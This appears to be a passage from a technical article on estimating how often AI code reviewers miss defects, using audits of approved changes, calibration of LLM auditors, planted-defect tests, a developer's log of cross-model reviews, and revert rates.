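A test set can't include types of defect that nobody thought of or that the hidden tests don't cover. An organization can find some of these by auditing a random sample of approved changes. The auditor checks each change thoroughly for defects of any kind, without seeing the AI reviewer's comments.

Suppose the author model submits 2,000 changes, 10% of them defective, and the reviewer has a miss rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The reviewer approves 1,680 changes, of which 60 are defective. An audit of 300 approved changes would find about 11 defective ones if the auditors missed nothing. The 95% confidence interval for 11 in 300 is about 1.8% to 6.5%, so the organization could conclude that roughly 30 to 110 of the approved changes are defective.

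Dividing 11 by 300 gives the share of approved changes that are defective, not the miss rate. To calculate the miss rate, auditors also need to examine some of the 320 changes the reviewer flagged, as they were when it reviewed them. If 44 of 100 are defective, the reviewer caught about 141 defective changes and missed about 62, for a miss rate of about 30%. But the number missed could be between 30 and 110, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 44%. An audit of this size can show that the test set was badly wrong, but it is too small to replace it.

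Audits also become less informative as the author model improves. If only 1% of the 2,000 changes were defective, an audit of 300 approved changes would find about one defective change. The organization can then audit a larger share of changes to sensitive code, such as payments, and weight the results by how common such changes are.

Published figures from live use rarely come with an audit of this kind. OpenAI reported that its Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely in its cloud service, and that 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. Comment counts like these don't show how many of the pull requests that received no comments contain defects.

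### When the auditor is a model

People may not have time to audit 300 changes, so an organization might ask a model to do it. Suppose the model finds 70% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. In the sample of 300, it would flag about 22 changes, of which 7 or 8 would be defective and 14 or 15 correct. If the organization counted every flagged change as defective, it would estimate that 7.3% of approved changes are defective, twice the true share.

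*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct such a count using a *calibration sample*, a set of items that both people and the model have judged. For an audit, the correction is:

True share = (flagged share − false flag rate) / (detection rate − false flag rate)

Here that gives (7.3% − 5%) / (70% − 5%), or 3.6%, which is right. But the answer depends heavily on the false flag rate, because most approved code is correct. Assuming a false flag rate of 3% would give 6.5% instead, and assuming 7% would give 0.5%. The confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty from the calibration sample as well as from the audit.

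A simpler solution is for people to check all 22 flagged changes, which removes the false flags. They then only need to estimate how many defects the auditor missed, by reading a random sample of the changes it passed.

The calibration sample should also consist of changes the reviewer approved. In the earlier example of reviewers A and B, B catches 80% of all defects but only half of those A misses. If B audits code A approved, it will find about 5 of the 11 defects in the sample. Dividing that count by B's general detection rate of 80% gives about 7, so the audit would understate the number of defects by more than a third. An auditor that is the same model as the reviewer could do even worse.

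Using one AI auditor to compare two reviewers raises the same problem, because the auditor may be better at finding the defects one reviewer misses than those the other misses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends against using one calibration for several models without evidence that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

### A planted-defect test of a working pipeline

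The seeded benchmark in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* is also a good example of testing a reviewer as one part of a larger system. The pipeline's AI reviewer comes from a different company than the author model, and it receives only the tools that pass the automatic checks. After the full test, the developer, Fang Zhou, reran the 65 planted defects with one check switched off at a time.

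| Checks in use | Planted defects that got through |
|---|---|
| All | 1 of 65 |
| All except the scan for invented data | 0 of 65 |
| All except the tool's own tests | 0 of 65 |
| All except the AI review | 46 of 65 |

The difference between 1 and 0 is noise, because removing a check can't make the system safer. The reviewer approved one defect in the full test but rejected the identical code in the other two runs. The last row is the useful result because it shows that the automatic checks couldn't replace the reviewer, although the reviewer caught everything that the scan or the tests would have stopped. An organization can run this kind of test to find out which of its checks catch defects that all the others miss.

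In the full test, the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed one of the 47 defects that reached it, a miss rate of 2% with an interval that reaches 11%. A language model read the reasons for the 46 rejections and judged that 44 named the planted defect. Counting the other two as misses raises the miss rate to 6%. The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, a false rejection rate of 58% with an interval from about 45% to 70%. Zhou accepted this rate because a false rejection only adds one more review and uses one of the author model's five attempts. A company whose engineers have to answer every objection might not accept it.

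Zhou chose the defects, so the 2% isn't a conditional miss rate for the agent that writes the tools. Eleven of the defects came from objections that the AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, which probably made the test easier because such a reviewer was already known to notice those errors.

The pipeline also produced ordinary code that could have filled this gap. In 25 separate trials, four author models wrote the same tool from the same instructions, and 21 trials ended with an approved tool. A thorough audit of those 21 tools would have provided evidence about the author models' own errors on this task, but little about their errors on other tasks.

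### A developer's log of second reviews

Paddo's log shows how hard it is to get a miss rate from ordinary records. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, paddo collected 597 reports from reviewers such as Codex, Grok and Gemini, and 51 of them covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of those, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed when it checked, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out.

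The log can't provide a miss rate because it doesn't record how many serious bugs Claude caught. At best, the figure of 29 out of 51 (57%) describes how often code that had passed Claude's review still contained a serious bug. Even that is doubtful, because the 51 reviews were the reports that paddo could match to an earlier Claude review, not a random sample of approved changes.

The 51 reviews also cover fewer than 51 changes. The serious bugs came from about 10 changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. That pull request was reviewed repeatedly because reviewers kept finding refund bugs. Repeating reviews while bugs keep appearing produces many reviews of bad changes and few of good ones, which raises the percentage.

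Some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude reviewed the code. Paddo acknowledged that new commits sometimes landed between the two reviews, and that fixes from one round may have caused bugs in the next.

Claude also decided which findings were real, and it rejected about a quarter of them. If Claude has a blind spot, it might reject a correct finding for the same reason it missed the bug. It might also accept a false finding that another model explains persuasively. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

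The log is good evidence that a review by another model can find serious bugs in code that Claude has already reviewed. But it doesn't show that the other model found them because of its origin, since Claude didn't do a second review for comparison. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and a second one at high effort might have found many of the same bugs.

Paddo could turn this workflow into a proper test with modest changes. Paddo would randomly select, say, 100 changes that Claude passed, instead of using the matched reviews. Claude and another model would each review every change again, exactly as it stood when Claude passed it. A person or a failing test, not Claude, would confirm the findings. Comparing the two sets of confirmed bugs would show how much the other model adds beyond a second review by Claude.

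### What Anthropic's revert figures can show

The Claude Code team at Anthropic runs layers of automated review before any human approval and judges its process by outcomes after the merge. Wang said the goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. The team measures how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved human work from review to repair.

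Review is also only one protection. After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the shared code. New features first reach Anthropic's own employees, then users who choose the newest release, and later everyone else. The team can quickly switch off a faulty feature or undo a change.

The revert rate is a sensible warning signal because it is easy to collect, covers all the team's merged work and doesn't depend on a judge model. The share of merged pull requests that were reverted fell while the number merged more than doubled, so there is no sign in these figures that faster merging caused a surge in bad changes.

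The share of pull requests that a team reverts can fall while the number of reverts grows. If a team reverts 2% of 1,000 pull requests in June and 1.2% of 2,000 in September, reverts rise from 20 to 24. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. A better author model makes fewer errors, and splitting work into smaller pull requests spreads the same number of errors over more of them. A team that switches off a broken feature or repairs it with a new change doesn't need a revert. Errors in the most recent pull requests have also had less time to cause problems.

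This also doesn't compare work before and after AI review, because Anthropic was already running its team of review agents on nearly every pull request in March 2026, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). To estimate how much the reviewer contributes, Anthropic could plant defects, as in the astrophysics pipeline, or audit a random sample of the changes the reviewer approved.

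Paddo's summary of Wang's post describes a practice closer to a direct test. The team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score. This is a good way to stop old errors from returning, but the score isn't a conditional miss rate, because incidents are defects that earlier versions of the process let through. The more the team tunes its reviewer on these cases, the less useful the score is for predicting how the reviewer will do on new ones, so the team also needs a set of defects that it never uses for tuning.

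### When an estimate expires

A miss rate applies only to the author, reviewer and kind of work for which it was measured. If the reviewer model, its prompt or its tools change, the organization can measure the rate again by running the new version on the stored defects. Suppose the new version misses 15 defects that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. A paired test gives p ≈ 0.04, which is reasonable evidence that the reviewer has become worse.

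The stored defects become much less useful when the author model changes, because they measure how well the reviewer catches the old model's errors, and the new model may make different ones. The organization has to collect new defects by giving its tasks to the new model. Better tests before the review have a similar effect, because they catch some of the defects that used to reach the reviewer. Moving to a new programming language or part of the business also changes the mix of defects, and the reviewer may not know the new requirements.

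A hosted reviewer can change even when its model's version number doesn't. The vendor Tenki described three changes to Claude Code that reduced its quality in the spring of 2026 without replacing the model. One, an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, was active from 16 to 20 April and lowered the results of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on Anthropic's own tests by 3%. Two of the three didn't appear in any list of product updates. An organization that relies on a hosted reviewer should rerun part of its test set regularly, even when nothing seems to have changed.
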